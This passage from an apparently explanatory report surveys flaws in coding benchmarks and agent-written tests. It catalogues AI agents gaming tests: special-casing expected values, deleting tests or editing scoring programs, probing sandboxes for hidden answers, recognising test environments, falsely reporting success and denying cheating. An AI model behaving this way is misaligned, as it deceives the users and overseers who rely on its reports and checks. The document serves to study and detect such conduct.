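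Developers reviewed all 500 tasks when OpenAI assembled the subset, which suggests that a case missing from a test is hard to notice. The tests may also look sufficient because the project developers' own fix handles the missing case. Whoever wrote the seaborn fix did not need a test using data with a gap in one column to get their own code right.

Yu and colleagues found a second problem, in how SWE-bench reads test results rather than in the tests themselves. The program that extracts results from a text log made mistakes when a test's name and result were on different lines. Fixing it changed the list of recognised tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passing.

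### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict, and some researchers think this is the bigger flaw in SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks.

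In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not mention. For example, the tests for one task imported a function, `get_annotation`. The developers had invented that name for their own fix, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the issue did not describe. One SymPy issue described one missing solution to an equation, but the developers had fixed three issues at once and the tests covered them all.

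The engineers examined only tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

Strict tests do not make up for weak ones. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` lowers an agent's score on that task, but it does not stop CodeStory's `Point2D` patch from passing. OpenAI's audit could reveal little about weak tests because it began with the tasks that models failed.

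Strict tests are also more of a problem for benchmarks than for working projects. The developers wrote the `get_annotation` test after choosing the name, and the benchmark then hid the test from the agent. In a live project, an agent can read the existing tests and see which names they use. If it changes one of those names and a test fails, the failure often reflects a real problem, because other code may rely on the same name.

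Another reason OpenAI abandoned the benchmark is that its issues and fixes are public, and all the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of them from memory. On one Django task, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had an `edit_only` parameter, which the hidden tests required but the issue did not explicitly request. A model that can recall the developers' fix is more likely to pass the tests, and its patch may also be more likely to be correct than one it would write for a new issue. Error rates from SWE-bench could therefore understate the rates on work that models have not seen before.

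OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Engineers who reviewed the suspicious tasks considered weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. Most of the other broken tasks had tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading.

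The same ambiguity limits what PatchDiff can show. In two of the four patches that Wang and colleagues cleared, the new test had used an invalid input, for which no behaviour was specified. Many of the 51 undecided cases involved details that the issue left open. One patch for the plotting library matplotlib fixed a crash when users saved a figure to a file. A reloaded figure lost the link to its display window with this patch but kept it with the developers' version. Nobody had specified which behaviour was correct. A stronger test could require the link, but somebody would first have to decide that users needed it.

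### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers can settle some of these questions because they know what the code is for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review agents' patches as if they were ordinary pull requests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written them.

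METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, after an adjustment for how strict the maintainers were. METR had included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The adjustment divides a model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%.

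Maintainers rejected some of the patches for failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, which tests ought to catch. But they also rejected patches for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which functional tests aren't meant to catch, so the rejections don't show that the tests missed faults in half of the patches. Much of the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus consisted of patches that no longer failed the tests but still had poor code quality.

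The comparison also favors the human patches, because developers had received comments and revised them before the original merge, while the agents had one attempt. METR warns against treating the result as a comparison under equal conditions.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found valid patches for only one of the issues. That rate is much lower than in OpenAI's audit, probably because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed. In METR's more ordinary selection of tasks, patches that failed the tests were nearly always invalid.

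### Defects found after the merge

The SWE-bench studies can't show whether the same tests would pass as many wrong patches written by people. The developers' patch is correct by definition, and nobody had a second developer fix each issue without seeing the tests. The closest substitute is to compare how often merged changes from agents and from people turn out to be faulty.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as the human ones or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

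*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports a similar result from inside one company. After their pull request was merged, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week if the request was labelled as AI-written. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers call the result only suggestive because they could not tell which earlier change a fix was meant to repair.

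These results are evidence against the idea that agents' faults get past a project's defences much more often than people's. But those defences include human review as well as tests. Dipongkor and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which 45.1% of agents' merged pull requests needed human revision, so reviewers may have removed faults that the tests missed. Agents also got easier work, as Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers used them mostly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, on which people might also have made few mistakes. Finally, both comparisons count only the bugs that someone has noticed, which may be a small share of the total for the most recent changes.

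## Do the tests agents write fill the gap?

When a project's existing tests never run the lines an agent has changed, the agent can write new tests. How much protection these add depends on where the agent gets the expected results. If it takes them from the code, the tests will pass even when the code is wrong. If it takes them from the request, it may misunderstand the request in the same way it did when writing the code, and the tests will miss the resulting defect.

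### Tests that record the fault

An agent that takes its expected results from the shop's function with the mistyped `>` might write this test:

```
def test_order_of_exactly_50_pays_shipping():
    order = Order(item_total=50, discount=0)
    assert shipping_fee(order) == 5
```

The test has a well-chosen input, a precise assertion and a clear name, so a reviewer who doesn't know the shop's rule could easily assume the test states it correctly. When someone later corrects the comparison, the test will fail, and they will have to work out whether the test or the correction is wrong. An agent told to make every test pass might put the fault back.

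Some tools deliberately copy the code's results into tests. *YATE* (2025) describes a tool that repairs failing model-written tests. If an assertion fails, the tool tries replacing the expected value with the value the code returned. If the code raises an error, the tool can rewrite the test to require that error. These repairs help protect correct behavior from later changes, but they also protect any faults already in the code.

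*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often models write such tests. The researchers planted small faults in 145 merged pull requests from three Python projects and kept those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5 then received the old code and the faulty new code, wrote a test for the changed lines, and had up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers ran each test on the faulty version and the correct one.

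| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the faulty code, failed on the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Failed on the faulty code, passed on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passed on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Failed on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that required the faulty behavior were at least three times as common as tests that caught it. Ordinary test generators would also have discarded the few that caught it, because they keep only tests that pass on the current code. In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check so a call with the default settings raised an error, and the model wrote a test that required that error.

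The researchers then followed the fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests. At the end, between 83% and 91% still enforced their fault, which is unsurprising because nothing in the simulation would lead anyone to fix it. It is more worrying that the developers' own later tests exposed 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

The model in this experiment had little chance of doing better, because it saw the code without a statement of what the change was for. But adding that statement may not help much. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected hard-to-catch faults from five small or mid-range models' solutions to programming problems, then had the models write tests. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written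 in a fresh conversation where the model saw only the task description.

Showing a model both the description and the code lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points compared with the description alone. Showing it only the code lowered detection by just another 1.9 points. Once the models could see the code, they mostly relied on it. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not bring detection back to the description-only level.

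The difference did not show up in coverage, which averaged more than 95% for every model both in the shared conversation and with the description alone. The tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults, so their advantage probably came from better assertions. Assertions were also the weak point in the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues.

*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that model-written tests exposed a bug much less often when they were written from the faulty code than when they were written from correct code. Most research on model-written tests could not have revealed this problem. Among the evaluations that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, this was the only one that had considered faulty code as the input.

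However, the tests that models write don't always match the code they are given. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made thousands of altered versions of existing programs, and many of the tests that models wrote for these versions still matched the original behaviour. Such a test catches the change if it was a mistake, but wrongly rejects it if it was deliberate.

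### The same misreading in code and tests

An agent can avoid basing its tests on its own code by writing them first or in a separate conversation. But in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, tests written from the description alone missed three quarters of the faults. Some of these tests probably lacked an input that would expose the fault. Others may have repeated the misunderstanding that caused it, though the experiment does not show how many.

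Suppose the shop's request says only "free shipping on orders of $50 or more". The model takes this to mean the total before discounts and writes the function accordingly. In a fresh conversation, it reads the sentence the same way and writes this test:

```
def test_discounted_order_ships_free():
    order = Order(item_total=60, discount=15)
    assert shipping_fee(order) == 0
```

The model wrote the test without access to the function, and the test even includes a coupon. It still passes on the faulty code, because the shop wanted this customer to pay for shipping.

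Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and take a majority vote, in the hope that the programs will not fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each program on a million inputs. Programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem.

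Models' errors may be even more alike than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A simple formula gives a sense of what such a correlation could mean for tests. Let *q* be the chance of misreading a requirement, the same for the code and the tests, and let *r* be the correlation between the two misreadings. Assume there is only one way to misread it. Then, if the code rests on a misreading,

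*chance that the tests repeat it = q + r × (1 − q)*

With *q* at 10%, the chance is 10% if the misreadings are independent, 28% if *r* is 0.2, and 79% if *r* is 0.77. Forecasting is very different from reading a software request, so these numbers are only an illustration.

Having a different model write the tests than wrote the code should help, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, especially if they came from the same developer. More accurate models also made more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. This suggests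 investigating when models disagree about a test's expected result, rather than accepting the majority answer.

A clearer requirement would address the cause. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) asked five models to write test oracles for ten real Java bugs from a stated requirement, without seeing the code. The oracles matched the requirement more closely than they matched the program's behaviour. But the researchers wrote each requirement after looking at how developers had fixed the bug, so they already knew which case mattered. In the shop example, someone would have to think of discounts before they could include them in the request.

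Even an imperfect description may be a better guide for writing tests than the code. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with task descriptions that earlier researchers had deliberately made vague or incomplete. Tests written from these descriptions still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code together.

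### What agents add to pull requests

In real projects, agents are writing tests more often. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents. The share that added or changed test files rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. In July, it ranged from 23% for Cursor to 58% for OpenAI Codex.

*Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) found tests about as often in agent-assisted pull requests (42.9%) as in human ones (40.0%). Where there were tests, they made up 40% of the changed lines in agent-assisted requests and 23% in human ones. When a request changed both code and tests, agent-assisted ones more often added new tests, while human ones more often edited existing tests. Leaving the old tests unchanged preserves what developers expected of the program, but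 the new tests may reflect only the agent's assumptions about it.

Tests written by agents look thorough. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) studied ten TypeScript projects with many AI-written tests, where AI accounted for 16.4% of the commits that added tests. The median AI-written test had two assertions, compared with one for human-written tests. The AI-written tests were slightly longer but had simpler logic, with few branches or loops.

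Yoshimoto and colleagues could measure coverage in only three of the projects. AI-written tests raised coverage more than human-written tests did in two of them, and human-written tests raised branch coverage more in the third. All the average changes were below a quarter of a percentage point, so they are weak evidence of which tests are better. Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents' tests also leave gaps when testing error-handling code.

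In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) classified the lines that agents had added to 86,156 test files and found weak assertions or none in 80.2% of cases. A weak assertion might check only that the shipping function returns something, while a strong one might check that the fee is 5. Projects merged 72.6% of the pull requests whose tests were all weak, adding those tests to their suites.

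The 80.2% figure probably exaggerates the problem. If an agent edits one line of an existing test, the assertions may be elsewhere in the file, where the classification would miss them. New files are a fairer measure, and the share of them with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Banik and colleagues did not classify human-written tests for comparison. Their data end in July 2025, so the figures may not describe current agents.

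The classification is also based on an assertion's form, not on whether the assertion is correct. The shop test that wrongly requires a fee of 5 counts as strong because it compares a value. Zhao and colleagues' test of whether two pieces of text match is correct and exposes a real fault, but it would count as weak because it only checks for "true".

Mocks can also make a test look stronger than it is. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment service that never charges a card. If a test of the shop's checkout replaces the shipping function with a mock that always returns 0, the test will pass whatever the real function does. Tests that check only whether the program called a mock seem to be rare. In Banik and colleagues' data, these and tests that only compare output with a saved copy made up less than 1% of the files. But a test can compare values and still mock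 the code that matters, so this figure does not show how common the problem is.

### How many faulty versions do the tests catch?

Running agents' tests on code known to be wrong gives a more direct answer. For *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 800 real issues, 500 of them from SWE-bench Verified. An AI agent altered the developers' fixes to imitate mistakes that models commonly make, producing 2,636 faulty variants. Each variant had to fail at least one of the developers' tests for the issue. The researchers then selected the variants that most often passed a set of trial tests written by a model.

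Models wrote tests for each issue without seeing the fix, and Sun and colleagues scored the tests on two measures:

*verified reproduction rate = issues whose new tests fail on the original bug and pass on the developers' fix ÷ all issues*

*relative detection rate = variants that the new tests catch and the existing tests miss ÷ all variants that the existing tests miss*

When a model writes a suite from scratch, there are no existing tests to subtract, so the detection rate is the share of variants the suite catches. The table shows results for the 500 Python issues. Mini-SWE-Agent is a simple program that lets a model work through typed commands, while Claude Code has special tools for editing files.

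| Model and agent | Task | Verified reproduction | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mini-SWE-Agent | New suite | 10.20% | 36.15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Code | New suite | 20.40% | 39.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | New suite | 29.80% | 63.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | New suite | 40.40% | 71.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | Improve a suite | 59.20% | 81.15% |

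The 10.20% and 36.15% highlighted in the paper's abstract are DeepSeek's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better, and both models date from 2025. Better editing tools raised the reproduction rate more than the detection rate. Even the best combination failed to write a valid test for the reported bug in about 60% of cases when it started from scratch.

The detection rates could be too high because the published definition does not require tests to pass on correct code, so a broken test that rejects everything could count as catching every variant. But the researchers also chose variants that model-written tests tend to miss, which lowers the rates. The developers' tests catch every variant because the researchers kept only variants that those tests catch, so the benchmark cannot show whether people write better tests than models.

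The results are more informative about mutation scores. For six of the seven models tested, the tests they wrote caught 72% to 75% of ordinary rule-based mutants but only 33% to 64% of the new variants. A team that used ordinary mutants to judge these six models' tests would have thought them nearly equal and overestimated how well they catch the kinds of mistakes that models make.

### When model-written tests caught more

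One comparison seems to point the other way. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with human-written tests on 29 bugs from the history of real Python projects. The model's tests caught 20 of the bugs (69%), and the human tests caught 5 (17.2%). Line coverage across the wider set of 52 tasks was similar, at 88.5% for the model's tests and 84.8% for the human ones.

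The model could draw on a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, which showed where the mistake was and how the corrected code behaved. Developers had written their tests for general use, either before the bug came to light or without it in mind. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and say that a direct comparison would need human testers with the same information. Developers who write a test while fixing a bug have that information, so their tests would be a fairer comparison.

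The researchers also show tests for a function in the video downloader youtube-dl that reads subtitle times. The human test used ordinary values such as "3.5" and "7s", plus an empty string and some letters. The model's test used ".5s", which the function could not read, and expected half a second. Its comments describe this as a commonly accepted format that "could be" valid for subtitles. The human test lacked this useful input, but the model's expected result is partly a guess about the requirement, even with the bug report and patch available.

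The result does support using models to write a regression test when someone fixes a bug. The model's tendency to follow the code helps here, because a developer has already corrected the code. An agent that has just written a new feature has no such patch, and Vathana and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear without one.

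## What agents have done to pass tests without doing the task

Test gaming, which researchers also call reward hacking or cheating, means passing tests without doing the task. It differs from a good-faith error, in which an agent can misread a request and write wrong code with matching tests, but it sometimes begins after an honest attempt has stalled. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that hard-code the answers to tests and agents that exploit the tests themselves. Agents have also tracked down finished solutions instead of writing their own, and have told users that work succeeded when it had not.

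### Special-casing the expected values

Code that special-cases a test recognises the test's input and returns the expected output. Suppose the shop's tests use orders of 10, 50 and 100. An agent could replace the shipping function with a table of the correct fees for those three orders. All three tests would pass, because each checks only the fee for its own order, but a customer with an order of 20 would get an error.

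In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had special-cased tests. On a larger scale, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a written specification and visible tests that checked its features one at a time. Hidden tests then combined those features, as a real user would. The 30 tasks ranged from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. According to The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026), every leading model did very well on the visible tests but regularly failed hidden ones. One solution was a 2,900-line table of memorised test cases. Other failures were subtle bugs, so the gap between visible and hidden test scores reflects honest mistakes as well as gaming.

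Special-casing can also be subtler than a table. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with known scoring flaws and a raised target that was hard to reach honestly (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model did an unusual amount of work outside the function that the task measured, and tuned its code to the evaluation data. Such a program may give correct answers but perform much worse on other data than its score suggests.

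### Changing the tests or the scoring

An agent that can edit a project's code can usually edit its tests too. It can delete a failing test, mark it to be skipped, or loosen its assertion to accept the wrong result. The suite then passes because it runs only the checks that remain.

Some agents have gone further and changed the scoring program. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3 model and mentions similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One task asked for a fast program to run on a graphics processor. The scoring program had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, so o3's code found that answer and returned it. It also interfered with the timing, so the program looked almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 changed how the scoring program compared results so that any result counted as correct. In a third,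 it replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that always reported success, and submitted a trivial program.

In these cases, passing the tests is no evidence that the code works. METR thought the immediate danger was small because the programs usually failed in obvious ways when someone looked at or used them, and because o3 openly described what it was doing.

METR had also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR saw on rare occasions. The comparison is informal, but it points to an assumption behind ordinary test suites. Projects let contributors edit their tests because they expect them to want working code, and that expectation has little to do with the kinds of mistakes people make.

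### Why coverage and mutation scores miss it

This example again uses the version of the shop's function with `>` typed instead of the required `>=`. The tests use orders of 10, 50 and 100, and the test at 50 fails. The table shows five ways to make the suite pass, with the mutation score calculated from PIT's default operators.

| What the agent does | Statement coverage | Mutation score | Orders that still go wrong |
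|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the comparison | 100% | 3/3 | None |
| Changes the expected fee at 50 from 0 to 5 | 100% | 3/3 | 50 |
| Accepts any fee at 50 that is not negative | 100% | 2/3 | 50 |
| Deletes the test at 50 | 100% | 2/3 | 50 |
| Replaces the function with a table of the three expected fees | 100% | 1/1 | All except 10, 50 and 100 |

Coverage is the same in every row. The mutation score is perfect for the real repair, but also for the altered expectation and the fee table. The fee table scores well because each entry exists to satisfy a test, so changing any entry makes a test fail.

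Deleting the test or loosening its assertion lowers the mutation score, and a team could notice the drop by comparing the score with the one from before the agent's change. But the score alone doesn't show that anyone altered the tests, since the suite also scored 2/3 before anyone had thought of testing an order of 50. Both measures describe only how well the current tests exercise the current code.

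Mutation analysis can help when an agent adds a special case to a rule that is still wrong. Suppose the function waives the fee above 55 dollars and has a special case for exactly 50. The mutant that changes "above 55" to "at least 55" survives, which points to a missing test at 55. That test exposes the fault if its expected fee comes from the shop's rule and not the code.

Comparing the test files before and after a change is a more direct check for tampering. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used this check on programming problems designed to make gaming easy, along with hidden tests and a language model that judged whether the agent had gamed the task. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Restoring the original tests before the final run would undo any edits to them but would not expose the table of fees. That takes an input the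 agent has not seen, such as an order of 20, or someone who reads the code.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's NIST, ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the software they needed. It found that agents also used this access to read newer versions of the library they were supposed to fix. OpenAI's o3, for instance, looked up the current code on GitHub or installed the latest release to read the existing fix.

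When an agent copies an existing fix, the tests pass because the fix is right. A programmer at work would normally be praised for finding and using such a fix, provided the licence allowed it. But the benchmark score no longer measures how well the agent would do on an issue that nobody has solved.

Other attempts are harder to defend as research. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

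METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains this as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half of the time. The result depended mainly on what METR did with the runs in which it had detected cheating:

| Runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
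|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Excluding the runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

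In October 2026, the model developer Liquid AI reported that one of its models had gamed coding tests and then recognised that it was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Owen (2026), in *What Liquid AI's test-cheating model means for you*, relays the story from the news site The New Stack and advises developers to protect their test files and rerun the tests themselves. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test environment, its behaviour there is weaker evidence of what it will do in a real project.

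An agent may also look for an existing solution when none is available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects: the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The tasks were ones that models solved only some of the time, and each model tried each task three times. Gui blocked the network, removed all later versions from each project's history and made the files read-only, so the agents could only study the code and propose a fix.

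Nearly every model still went looking for the fix. Gui sorted the attempts into three levels of severity:

- At the lowest level, the agent looked for later versions of the code through the project's version history or online.
- A more serious attempt involved searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted versions.
- At the highest level, the agent searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probed the limits of the sandbox.

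While working on a timing bug in Linux, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote in its reasoning that benchmarks often copy a project at an old version and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. It searched for the fix, and when the searches failed, it settled on its own plan. GLM-5.3-Flash remembered that a fix for an FFmpeg bug existed and tried to download it. When it couldn't, it worked out a fix from the code.

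Attempts were more common on harder tasks. There were none on two simple tasks, correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a label to an image format. Claude Opus 4.8 was flagged on only one task, which concerned a build failure, and Gui considers the model's search through installed packages a normal part of that job. Gui did not test any GPT models.

These results show that the models tended to search for the answer, but not that searching led to faulty code. The instructions, as Gui describes them, told the model to act as a coding agent and encouraged it to reason step by step, so they may not have made clear that looking for a published fix was not allowed. Unclear instructions are a less plausible explanation for searching the whole disk for hidden tests. Gui believes the models learned this behavior in training environments that accidentally contained the answers,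 but this experiment could not test that directly.

### Reporting success falsely

A user who reads only an agent's summary can be misled even when the test results are accurate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, describes an agent that had to remove a feature and convert the tests that depended on it. One test kept failing, and the agent deleted it. The agent noted the deletion in its private reasoning, but in its report to the user it marked the integration tests as converted with a green tick and listed 16 converted tests in the file that had contained the deleted one.

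Once the test was deleted, it could no longer make the suite fail. Deleting a test can be right when the feature it checks is gone, but the user needed to know about the deletion to judge whether it was right in this case.

Agents can also misdescribe their own code. In runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 had stated slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The model's explanations were so convincing that the grader had seemed to be wrong. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

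Asking an agent whether it cheated may not get a truthful answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges instances of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". It is safer for a project to take the test results from its own server and check which tests ran.

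### Gaming or an honest mistake?

Gaming the tests and making an honest mistake can produce the same wrong code. A programmer who misunderstands a rule might write a function that works only for the examples in the tests, and so might an agent that never considered other inputs. A failed hidden test shows that the code is wrong, but not whether the cause was gaming or a mistake.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) gives agents tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification fails these tests, so passing them indicates that the agent put the tests ahead of the instructions.

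Otherwise, the evidence has to come from what the agent did and wrote along the way. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-processor task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its conduct was acceptable, so not every case involved a known violation. METR also describes a task in which agents often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. It counted these attempts as reward hacking but was unsure whether they were really cheating. Britain's AISI counts hard-coded answers as "cheating" without necessarily implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

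Edits to tests are similarly hard to judge, because tests contain mistakes too. Transluce judges an edit by whether the test still distinguishes correct from incorrect code as well as it did before. If a test fails because its sample data lacks a required field, adding the field is a repair, but removing the failed assertion is gaming. By this standard, an agent that changes the shop's expected fee on an order of 50 from 0 to 5 has repaired the test if the shop does charge for that order and spoiled it if not, and a reviewer can't tell which from the edit alone.

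Transluce distinguishes false reports that have some basis, such as when an agent misreads a test summary, from invented ones, such as when an agent reports the result of a test it never ran. It can treat an invented report as severe even without evidence that the agent meant to mislead.

The distinction matters more to the team deciding what to do next than to the user who receives the broken code. More varied tests would help if the agent made an honest oversight, but they would not help much if it could delete them.

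### How often it happens in ordinary use

Most of these cases come from evaluations, where tasks are hard and the scoring is often easy to find. Transluce looked instead at about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from its own staff's use of agents. It measured "overselling", which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. It also measured "monitor evasion", which means weakening a check on the work without permission, for example by skipping a required review or disabling tests.

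Claude Opus 5 judged each session against detailed written rules. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each verdict of severe misconduct, and the researchers reviewed disagreements as they refined the rules. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant, such as inventing a test result, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

| Conduct | SWE-chat, any | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, any | Transluce, severe |
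|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Transluce's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the SWE-chat sessions. Pooling the two collections gives about 1%. The milder cases are much more common, but many are minor. In one, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it.

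The table does not give a rate of test gaming, because both categories include conduct unrelated to tests. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty replies, and the agent made up the user's answers and recorded them as decisions. In a case that did involve tests, an agent turned off type checking, which looks for mismatched kinds of data, across two directories of test files to avoid fixing the errors it had found. Agents often justified skipping failing tests by saying the failures were old or unrelated to their change, but they rarely checked.

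Almost half of the severe monitor evasion cases came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit review rules for agents to break. Sessions without any required checks could not contain evasion. The judges saw the transcripts but not the full code, so they could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered, and they had trouble catching agents that misled by leaving something out.

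About four fifths of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer current. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

User complaints cover a wider range of projects. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, from sources such as GitHub and the forum Hacker News. A language model labelled 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking and 45 (1.2%) as test tampering, and a report could have several labels. The collectors do not present the reports as verified events.

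The 1.2% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents tamper with tests. People post about problems that annoy or alarm them, and only if they notice them. A deleted database is easy to notice, but a special case that satisfies every test may stay in the code for months without anyone complaining. The collection does show that people working outside evaluation laboratories have accused agents of tampering with tests, and researchers can investigate those specific accounts.

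## How often current models game tests, and why

People who study test gaming disagree about whether it is becoming rarer. In September 2026, MIRI wrote that modern agents often cheat, sometimes while mentioning in their reasoning the instructions that forbid it. In December, Cawley's article on the newest models included the line "The end of reward hacking?" The disagreement comes partly from differences in the tasks, some of which an agent cannot finish honestly.

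### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* uses 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in one of two ways, so that an agent can pass only by gaming them. The table shows both changes applied to the online shop, where an order of 100 should ship free.

| Tests | Fee required for an order of 100 | How an agent could pass |
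|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | Write the function correctly |
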